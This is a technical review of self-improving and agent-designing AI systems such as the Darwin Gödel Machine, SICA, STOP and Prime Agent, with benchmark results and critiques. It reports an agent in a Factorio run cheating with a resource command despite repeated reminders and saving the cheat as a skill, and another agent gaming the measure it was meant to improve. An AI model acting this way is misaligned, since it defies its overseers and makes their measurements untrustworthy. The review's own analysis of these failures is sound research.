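In *Weak-for-Strong* (2025), Nie, Feng and colleagues train a model with 7 billion parameters to design workflows for stronger models. The trained designer still needs a short search, with ten rounds of testing and revision, to produce one workflow per benchmark. After each round, it receives the workflow's validation score and some of the questions the workflow got wrong.

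A workflow receives a training reward of 1 if it beats every earlier validation score, 0.5 if it beats only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. To collect examples, Nie and colleagues had the designer write five candidates at each step and continued from the best. They then trained the designer to imitate the candidates, weighting each by exp(reward/0.4), so a candidate that set a new record counts about 12 times as much as one that brought no improvement. The training took one GPU hour.

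With GPT-4o mini running the workflows, the trained designer averaged 74.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for LLM Debate, the best hand-made method. The same ten-round search without this training averaged 69.1, so the search accounts for about half of the gain. GSM-Hard again has a large effect, and without it the lead over the best hand-made method shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. The designed workflow scored 76.6 on GSM-Hard and LLM Debate 49.5, probably because the designer can use a function that runs Python, which makes arithmetic with large numbers easy. On GPQA and HumanEval, the two benchmarks not used in training, the lead was about five points.

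*Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar idea to harnesses. It trains a designer on the outcomes of its revisions to the harness, while the model inside the harness stays frozen. It then freezes the designer too and tests it on benchmark families that were not in the training data.

### Writing tools during a task

An agent that can run commands can also write itself new tools, since a tool can be just a script. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash, and leaves its loop unchanged. It expands the first prompt with instructions and examples for creating tools. After every command, it also sends the model a short message prompting it to review its steps and decide whether a new tool would help.

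Many of the resulting tools replace awkward commands. The standard editing command sed reports success even if the text it should replace isn't in the file, so an agent may wrongly believe it has made a change. The agent wrote a tool that prints a warning in that case. Other tools suit a single problem. For a bug in a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script that displays files in MARC, a format for publication records, as readable text. Xia and colleagues argue that nobody could prepare such a tool in advance, because the need for it only becomes clear partway through the work.

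On SWE-bench Verified, the additions raised the share solved with all four models they tested:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The cost per problem changed little, from 56 to 68 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 28 to 27 cents with GPT-5.

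A smaller test on 50 problems suggests that the repeated reminder matters more than the initial instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without tool creation, 64% with only the instructions, and 76% with both the instructions and the reminder. It made about as many tools with the reminder (3.3 per problem) as with only the instructions (2.9). Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads to more useful tools. But they did not test a reminder that didn't mention tools, so pausing to reflect may have helped. The 14-point gain is also much larger than the gain of about five points on the full benchmark, so some of it is probably luck.

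A weak model can do worse with this freedom. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14%. Its run records showed that it did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

### Revising prompts, skills and memory during a run

Prime Agent, an open-source harness that the company Prime Intellect released in August 2026, lets the model change more than its tools. The model works in a Python session that stays open throughout the run. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of entries that the model can create, update or delete. Prompt notes hold instructions, memories hold facts, skills hold procedures that the agent can run, and subagent specifications hold reusable roles for helpers. Continual Harness, the part of the harness that manages these entries, was tested earlier on two Pokémon games. It started with no memories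 or hand-made tools and got through the early and middle stages (Karten, *Continual Harness*).

The agent can request an edit directly, or a separate model call can review recent events and propose one. After the current turn ends, the harness applies the edit and records what triggered it and what it should achieve. The next prompt includes the new text. The agent cannot change the base prompt.

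Prime Intellect's best-known result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. In the company's launch post, Karten, Zhang and Thomas report a score of 95.5% with Claude Opus 5. The technical paper describes this as a rise from 30%, but it compares against published scores because the team's own runs in Claude Code and Codex scored lower. The team acknowledges that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. It also cannot separate the effect of the agent's revisions from that of other features, such as the open Python session.

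Direct comparisons on other tasks show smaller differences. With Opus 5, Prime Agent scored higher than Claude Code on six of nine tasks with long inputs or outputs, though by less than two points on four of them. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, the choice of harness had little effect compared with the variation between runs.

### Creating subagents

A main model can also design agents by delegating. It splits the task, writes instructions for each part, and starts a subagent (another agent with its own message history) to carry them out. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for models in this role, the main model specifies each subagent's role, model, tools, and context or instructions.

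Real systems leave some of these choices to the model and fix others in advance. In Prime Agent, the model decides how to divide the work, how many subagents to start, and whether to run them in parallel. The harness makes each subagent a copy of Prime Agent, with its own Python session and the same basic abilities as the main agent, and allows it to message only its parent, its siblings and its own subagents. The harness also includes the subagents' tokens in the total token count. In a seven-day run of the factory-building game Factorio, Claude Sonnet 5 created 633 subagents in 149 batches, with at most seven working at once.

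*AOrchestra* (2026) fixes more of the prompt in advance. Each subagent's prompt is a template with blanks for the task, the context and the available tools. The rest of the template sets the reply format and a step limit, and one version includes an instruction to finish immediately when five steps remain. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that defines even the subagents' roles in advance. For example, its "code explorer" can read files but not change them. The main model only chooses which specialists to start and what to ask them.

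Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a model to delegate work by starting subagents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the result Agent Swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the reported maximum as 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. The reported maximum for the later Kimi K2.6 is 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

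A model trained this way could learn to start subagents that contribute nothing. To discourage this, Kimi's developers measure the length of a run in "critical steps":

critical steps = Σ_t ( S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) )

At each stage, the formula adds the main model's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the main model takes 2 steps and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 20. The stage then counts as 22 critical steps, although the agents took 44 steps in total. Splitting the 20-step job into two jobs of 10 would reduce the count to 14, but splitting the 10-step job would leave it at 22. The measure rewards speed and does not penalise a swarm for using more total tokens.

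### Comparisons with a single agent

A team of agents can score higher just because it uses more computation, so a fair comparison gives a single agent the same budget. Kimi's published scores do not account for differences in computation. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the *Kimi K2.5* model card reports 60.6% for a single agent and 78.4% for the swarm. But a single agent with context management, which keeps a long history manageable, scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require subagents. On WideSearch, another research test, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%.

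Ye and colleagues counted model calls and found that MAS-GPT had the best score and used the fewest calls of the four methods they compared. But the number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because some calls are much longer than others. Karten and colleagues gave Prime Agent and the model makers' own harnesses equal time limits in a GPU programming test. The harnesses solved similar shares of the tasks, and Prime Agent used fewer tokens. The test compared whole harnesses, so it cannot show whether several agents work better than one.

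In tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues, a simple majority vote beat agent designs found by searching over whole benchmarks. This gives some reason to doubt that designing an agent for a single question helps, though a design written for one question could do better than those found for a whole benchmark.

### What persists, and what catches a bad design

A design written for one request is used without first being tested on many questions, as each design in a long search is. The consequences of this lack of testing depend partly on how long the design stays in use.

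| System | What remains after the task | What can reveal a bad design |
|---|---|---|
| MAS-GPT, ScoreFlow | The trained designer | A crash, or a check of the final answer |
| Live-SWE-agent | Nothing | Tool output and the project's tests |
| Prime Agent | The session's history, and entries saved for later sessions | Feedback from the task, or a review of saved edits |

MAS-GPT has the least protection against faulty designs. Its training data contains only systems that worked, which makes a good design more likely, but a function it generates can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. Weak-for-Strong protects better against such mistakes because it tests each workflow on validation questions, which requires more than one call.

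If a script crashes, Live-SWE-agent sees the error and can repair the script or go back to ordinary commands. Mistakes that produce plausible output are harder to notice. One search tool it wrote shows only the first 20 matches to save space, so the agent could miss a relevant match further down. Any such mistake affects only one task, because Live-SWE-agent discards its tools at the end. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later, which would also preserve any mistakes in them.

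The main model can check subagents' work in a different way, because it reads their results and can ask again. But if a subagent's instructions leave out something important, it may follow them exactly and return a useless result.

Prime Agent stores old versions of its entries, so a user can undo a harmful edit once somebody has recognised it as harmful. In another Factorio run, the agent found a command that puts resources directly into its machines. It used the command despite repeated reminders not to cheat, then saved it as a skill. Feedback from the game could not reveal the problem, because cheating improved the measured result. Karten and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access they need and checking the state of the game independently.

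Even an edit that really improves an agent on its current task can make it worse at earlier ones. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) observes that most methods for revising harnesses evaluate a change by its effect on current tasks. It also measures whether the harness keeps its earlier abilities as changes accumulate.

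## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's harness is a program, so improving it is a programming task. Meta Agent Search gives this task to a fixed designer, but a coding agent could improve its own code with the same tools it uses to fix bugs in other projects. If a version that fixes more bugs is also better at editing itself, each improvement makes the next one easier.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this link between the two skills a key assumption. It is plausible but not certain. Improving an agent starts with deciding what would make it better. SWE-bench doesn't test this, because it measures how well an agent carries out changes that somebody else has asked for, such as fixing a reported bug. Ren and colleagues point out that coding does have a practical advantage, since automated tests provide plenty of feedback.

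### Two early self-editing agents

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while it runs. It can read its code from the computer's memory, test its current method on validation questions, replace any part of the code (including the part that decides what to replace), and start another round.

The agent started with plain chain of thought and worked on the four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues had used for Meta Agent Search, again with GPT-3.5 answering the questions. It scored 64.2% on the MGSM math questions, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search, but it led by at most 1.5 points on the other three benchmarks. Even on math, the agent is not clearly better, because Meta Agent Search scored 67.5% when it started from an empty archive.

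An unrestricted version scored much higher, for example 55.7% instead of 34.9% on GPQA. Yin and colleagues found that this was mainly because the agent called stronger models such as GPT-4o. In another test, the agent played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its method, it replaced the model with an ordinary search program and solved every puzzle.

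Letting an agent edit its own editing code adds a risk that a fixed designer avoids. Of 100 runs on MGSM, four ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed for further edits. In 14 runs, the final agent was worse than the first. Solving math problems is also a different skill from editing code, so a better MGSM score gives little reason to expect better edits.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, therefore tested their agent, SICA, mostly on coding. In each round, the best version so far looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and adds it to its own code. "Best" refers to a utility that also rewards low cost and speed:

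U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

For example, solving a task in 150 seconds for $2 gives a utility of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. If the agent is still running after 300 seconds, the program stops it and halves the utility.

SICA ran for 15 rounds at a cost of about $7,000, mostly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified started at 17%, reached 47% in round 9, fell to 27% in round 13 and peaked at 53% in round 14. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, and the peak is the highest of 16 scores, so some of the gain is probably luck.

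The time limit probably also lowered the starting score, because the first version could only change a file by rewriting all of it, which is slow. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper editing.

Self-editing brought little improvement on the AIME math competition and GPQA. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79%, while SICA's first version, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude instructions on how to reason disrupt a model that has already learned to reason in training.

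The agent also had trouble thinking of changes that were both new and useful, a skill that bug-fixing benchmarks do not measure. A poor early idea, such as storing copies of open files, often led to a series of variations on it.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from a deliberately simple agent with a bash tool and an editing tool that can display, create, or completely overwrite a file. In the SWE-bench experiment, the agent uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to solve tasks and to edit itself. Each iteration has five steps.

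1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It lists possible improvements, chooses one, and describes it in the form of a GitHub issue, like the ones in SWE-bench.
3. The parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, with its own code as the project to change. The edited copy is the child.
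4. The child attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
5. The program adds the child and its score to the archive if the child runs and can still edit code. Otherwise it discards the child.

In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code. A child does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive, so a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to a better agent.

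The second step weakens the link between coding and self-improvement, because o1 decides what to change and the parent only carries out the change. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had at the time. They see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself.

The agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues explain that searching over these rules too could take exponentially more computation. The models' weights also stay fixed. Hyperagents, a later system, makes more of the process editable. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also does this, by letting a frozen model rewrite both its harness and the strategy for finding better harnesses, within an outer layer that the model cannot change. This raised scores on several text-based games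 of moderate difficulty, but not on a version of NetHack that was too hard for the model.

### How the DGM chooses a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight *w*, the product of a score term *s* and a novelty term *h*:

w = s · h

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (score − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + number of working children)

Here *score* is the share of benchmark tasks the agent has solved, and a working child is one that can still edit code. The program divides each agent's weight by the total weight to get the probability of choosing that agent. It excludes only agents with a perfect score.

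| Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Probability if these were the only three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 7% |

The first two agents are equally good, but the program is five times as likely to pick the one without children. The third agent's low score reduces its chance of being picked even more. But once an agent that scores 0.5 has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below that of the third agent, which has none. The search therefore concentrates on good agents at first and eventually returns to ones it has rarely picked.

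### Results in 2025

The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money went to testing, since running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. OpenHands, a coding agent built by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude.

Those 200 tasks come from only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and most are from the web framework Django, so the result is not a score on the whole benchmark. It is also far below what simple harnesses now achieve with newer models. For example, mini-SWE-agent reached 74.2% on the full set with Gemini 3 Pro.

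Polyglot is much cheaper to run, at about $5 for 60 exercises with o3-mini. The score on the 50 exercises used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On all 225 exercises, the same agent scored 30.7%, up from a starting score of 14.2%. The gain may be smaller on the full set because the search partly selected for luck on its 50 exercises. The search still seems fairly repeatable, since three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

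### What the agent changed

The final SWE-bench agent differs from the first one by six main edits:

- It checks that its patch changes at least one source file other than the tests, and tries again if not.
- It can view a range of lines instead of a whole file.
- It can replace one string in a file instead of overwriting everything. The tool reports an error if the string is missing or appears more than once.
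- When the history exceeds the model's input limit, it summarises the older messages and keeps the last two.
- It writes up to three patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose between them.
- It shows earlier patches and their test results to the model before the next attempt, and asks a model to choose only if the best patches have equal scores.

The string replacement tool led to many further improvements in descendant agents. SICA, which also began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, made a similar change. Both systems may have done so because their starting agents had the same obvious limitation.

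The last two edits help partly by using more computation. An agent that writes three patches and picks the best would probably beat the starting agent even if both had the same tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They did not compare the final agent with the starting agent given several attempts, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain comes from better tools.

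Two of this agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### Ablations

Zhang and colleagues also ran three ablations, versions of the DGM with one part removed or changed. In the first, the starting agent makes every edit, so the designer never improves, as in Meta Agent Search. The second has no archive and always edits the latest working agent. The third always builds on the agent with the best score, as SICA does.

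| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed designer | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive matters most. Without it, scores rose by only three points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot, because one bad edit affects everything that follows. With a fixed designer, SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 when the designer also improved, so most of the gain did not require a better designer. Choosing parents from a broad range of agents mattered about as much as self-editing.

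The 11-point advantage over the fixed designer is the study's best evidence that self-editing helps. The share of children that could still edit code also supports this, at 51.3% for the full DGM and 32.5% for the fixed designer. But all versions ran for the same number of iterations, and their budgets differed. The full DGM cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the runs with a fixed designer and without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a costlier method that keeps improving is better than one that stops. That may be true, but the fixed-designer run might also have produced a better agent with another $12,000.

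### Testing the transfer claim

If self-editing finds generally useful tools, the final agent should also outperform the starting agent when both run on models that weren't used in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the model in each agent and comparing the two agents.

| Search | Model in the test | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
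| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the harness clearly transferred. It raised the score more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search. Part of the reason may be that the starting harness was poor, since the newer Claude model scored slightly lower in it than the older one.

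The Polyglot results suggest that the improvements do not carry over between models, although Zhang and colleagues also cite these results as evidence of transfer. Each Claude model solved about three more exercises out of 225, which could easily be chance. The Claude models already solved about a third of the exercises with the starting harness, while o3-mini solved a seventh. The search may mostly have corrected problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

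This also makes the Polyglot ablation harder to explain. In that experiment, o3-mini solved the exercises, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the agents while they edited themselves. The final harness barely improved Claude's own score on Polyglot, so the full DGM's ten-point lead over the fixed designer there must come from something other than Claude getting better at such exercises. The evolved tools may have helped Claude with the larger job of editing an agent, or the lead may come from variation between runs.

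Transfer between benchmarks was also lopsided. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly matching the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. SWE-bench's large, multi-file projects may have led to more generally useful tools than Polyglot's short exercises did. Transfer between programming languages worked better. In a separate run that used only Polyglot's Python exercises, the final agent did about as well on the other languages as one developed on all of them.

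### The diagnosing model saw the private tests

An agent that could read SWE-bench's grading tests could write code just to pass them. In the DGM, the coding agent does not see these tests, but o1's prompt for diagnosing a failure contains them and their results. The prompt also includes an instruction to propose something that is not specific to one issue or project.

Zhang and colleagues raise the concern that solutions to benchmark tasks could end up in the agent's code. They report that they inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, and that improvements often carried over to other tasks and models. The edits shown in the paper support the finding from their inspection, since none of the six main changes to the SWE-bench agent contains the answer to a task.

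The tests could still influence the results less directly. Since o1 can see what the tests check, it can recommend general features that happen to suit those tasks, and the search then scores the child agents on the same tasks. The SWE-bench agent's Polyglot score is the best evidence against this concern, because nothing o1 learned from SWE-bench tests could reveal solutions to Polyglot exercises. In a separate experiment on made-up tool calls, one agent did cheat on the measure it was supposed to improve.

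### Sharing experience between branches

In the DGM, a child inherits only from its own line of ancestors. If one branch develops a good search tool and another a good editing tool, no agent gets both unless one branch reinvents the other's tool. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing two parents at a time and letting each learn from the other.

They rank the agents in the archive by

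score · √novelty

To measure novelty, they list the tasks each agent solved and calculate the list's distance from those of the four most similar agents. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity that El and colleagues used. Suppose one agent solves 60% of the tasks with a novelty of 0.04, and another solves 50% with a novelty of 0.09. The first scores 0.6 · √0.04 = 0.12 and the second 0.5 · √0.09 = 0.15, so the weaker but more unusual agent ranks higher. The measure's bias towards weak agents could also affect this ranking.

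Each parent agent contributes its past code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, and the log and result of that attempt. An o1 model reads both parents' records and writes separate instructions for each. Each parent then edits its own code to make a child.

Weng and colleagues compared this method with their rerun of the DGM. Each run produced 60 agents on SWE-bench and cost about $13,000.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | DGM rerun | Group-Evolving Agents |
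|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

To save money, Weng and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first part of each run and then switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gain over the starting agent therefore comes from the stronger model rather than the harness. Both methods switched at the same point, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either one with the starting agent.

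Even this comparison has a problem on SWE-bench, where the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. No whole number of tasks out of the full 500 gives 56.7%, but 34 out of 60 does. A score of 71.0% is possible on 500 tasks but not on 60. On Polyglot, both scores fit a set of 60 exercises, on which they differ by 12.

Weng and colleagues traced how useful tools spread. The best agent from their method had eight of nine important tools, and the best DGM agent had five. The DGM had also discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. This supports their explanation better than their count of ancestors does. Their best agent had 17 ancestors and the DGM's had nine, but a method that combines two parents will tend to give an agent more ancestors whether or not they contribute anything useful.

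"Group-Evolving Agents" also describes a test in which the code of some agents was broken on purpose. Its system repaired the code in 1.4 iterations on average, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) took five. A broken agent in the group-evolving system could learn from a working partner, while one in the DGM had only its own records.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists 53.0% for SICA, 50.0% for the DGM and 71.0% for Group-Evolving Agents in one table. These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the models and task selections differ.

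### Learning from comparisons

A single failed attempt is weak evidence about what is wrong with an agent, because the failure could come from a bad tool, a misleading prompt or a peculiarity of the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent pairs of attempts to compare. It starts from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by the success of their descendants, and adds two kinds of edit to the usual one based on a single failure.

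In the first comparison, the agent looks for a weakness that shows up in its own attempts at two tasks. In the second, it compares its failed attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from a different branch, which may have succeeded. The failing agent tries to identify what the other did differently and adapt that to its own code, rather than copy the other's code. To make such pairs more common, the program favours tasks that some agent has already failed.

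Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simplified model. Let *C* be the parts of the harness that could explain a failure, *M* the parts that are really faulty, and *r* the chance that the agent repairs a faulty part once it works on it. If it picks a part of *C* at random, the chance of a successful repair is

p = r · |C ∩ M| / |C|

Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the harness, one of which is faulty, and *r* is 0.8. If the agent examines only this failure, the chance of a successful repair is 0.8 · 1/10 = 8%. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only four parts, the chance rises to 0.8 · 1/4 = 20%. But if the failures have different causes, all four shared parts may be fine, and comparing the failures misleads the agent. In simulations, the method's advantage disappeared when comparisons didn't make a successful repair more likely.

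In the experiments, the agents ran on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each search created 24 new agents and made 200 attempts at tasks, an average of about eight per agent. The DGM tested every working child agent on at least 60 SWE-bench tasks.

| Benchmark (subset of 60 tasks) | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
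| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to only three tasks. The lead on Polyglot, about nine exercises, is more convincing. The agents had no access to private tests or their results during the search, so the concern about the DGM's diagnosing model does not apply.

The ablations on Polyglot are less clear than Liu and colleagues suggest. The score was 79.7% without comparisons between tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between agents. Both are close to the 77.9% scored by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither. Perhaps the two kinds of comparison help only in combination, but differences between runs could also explain these scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat the search.

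The agents transferred better than the DGM's Polyglot agent did. Without further editing, the one developed on Polyglot raised Qwen's score from 16.7% to 26.7% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro. It also raised the score from 41.7% to 55.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3% on the Pro subset and 43.3% on the Multilingual one.

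The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified also raised the scores of two DeepSeek models that were not used in the search, DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50.0% to 66.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent reached 60.0% and 70.0% with the same models, so most of the improvement did not depend on comparisons.

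## Judging and improving the ability to make better agents

The searches described so far choose agents by how well they solve tasks. An agent that edits itself must also be able to produce agents that solve tasks better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at producing improved agents. In other domains, an agent can improve at its task without getting better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry, which would not make it any better at editing its own code.

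### Repeated and recursive improvement

Suppose a designer raises an agent's score by two points in each of 20 rounds but gets no better at designing. The agent's score rises by 40 points through repeated improvement. The improvement would be recursive if the changes also made the designer better, so that gains in one round helped produce gains in later rounds. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also holds that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

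A direct way to test whether a designer has become better at improving agents is to give an early and a late version of it the same starting agent and the same number of attempts, then compare the gains. A rising score over time is not enough evidence that the designer has improved. The score may also flatten while the designer is still improving, because the last unsolved tasks tend to be the hardest, and a good designer may gain less on them than a poor one gained on easy tasks.

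In their survey, Ren and colleagues distinguish skills that act on the task, such as a routine for searching files, from skills that act on the agent, such as a routine for patching the agent's own tools. The process becomes recursive once the agent can also improve the patching routine.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried a simple form of this loop, in which a program for improving programs works on its own code. They call this program the improver. It takes in a utility function *u* that scores solutions, a current solution *s* (also a program) and a language model *L*, and it returns a new solution:

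s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first version, the seed improver, asks the model for several improved solutions, scores each one with *u* and returns the best.

To improve an improver in the same way, Zelikman and colleagues needed a score for improvers. They use the average score of the solutions an improver returns on a set of tasks *D*, which they call the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

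If an improver returns programs that score 55%, 60% and 80% on three tasks, its meta-utility is 65%. Since the improver is itself a program and û is itself a utility function, the improver can take its own code as the solution to work on:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In round 1, the seed improver prompts the model for better versions of its own code, tests each on the tasks and returns the best. In round 2, that version does the same with its own code. The prompt describes the meta-utility but not the individual tasks, so the model cannot tailor the improver to them.

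The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new instances started at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. The average fell with GPT-3.5, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. It also fell with the open model Mixtral, but more slowly, because Mixtral mostly made small, harmless changes such as rewording the prompt.

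GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. In one kind of failure, the model proposed improvers that replaced random strings in a program, with a low probability for each line. This did little harm to a short puzzle solution, but it damaged the improver's own longer code when the improver worked on itself.

GPT-4 wrote more useful improvers. Many used beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and builds on each. One improver from a ten-round run kept the three best solutions and sometimes raised the model's temperature to get more unusual proposals. Some of GPT-4's techniques resemble ones that researchers published only after its training data ended in 2021.

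Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from four rounds on the parity puzzle and applied it to five other problems without further changes.

| Problem | Initial solution | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (logic formulas) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut (dividing a network) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
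| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The model had clearly written a better program for improving solutions. It is less certain that the program is also better at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that it need not be. They compared its results on the parity puzzle with those of two simpler improvers, one that makes a single attempt and one that repeatedly builds on the best solution so far. Neither comparison had the seed improver revise the later improvers, which would show whether the later ones are better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues do not call the method full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

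### Judging an agent by its descendants

The meta-utility evaluates an improver by the solutions it directly produces. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) considers all of an agent's descendants. The DGM favors parents with high scores, but a high-scoring agent may have children that lead to no further improvement, while a weaker one may have descendants that keep improving.

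The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) takes its name partly from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in the clade of a when the search ends ]

where U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E averages over the ways the search could continue. A mediocre agent has a high CMP if building on it tends to lead to an excellent one.

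Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also judged a change by its long-term effects. As Ren and colleagues explain in their survey, its proofs had to account for every later self-modification. Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, under assumptions such as repeatable tests and proofs that cost nothing. The theorem gives no guarantee for the real search, which only has an estimate:

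estimate(a) = tests passed in the clade / all tests run in the clade

An invented family tree shows the effect. A and B are both children of the starting agent.

| Agent | Parent | Own results | Own score | Clade results | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting agent | 6 of 10 | 60% | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 5 of 10 | 50% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| A2 | A | 4 of 10 | 40% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
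| B | Starting agent | 5 of 10 | 50% | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| B1 | B | 7 of 10 | 70% | 23 of 30 | 77% |
| B2 | B1 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 16 of 20 | 80% |

A has a better score than B, but B has the better estimate because its descendants did well. B2 has no descendants yet, so its estimate is its own score. The method therefore uses no more information about new agents than the DGM does.

The estimate is an average, whereas the definition uses only the best descendant. HGM brings the two closer by running more tests on agents that do well, which gives their results more weight, as with B2 in the table.

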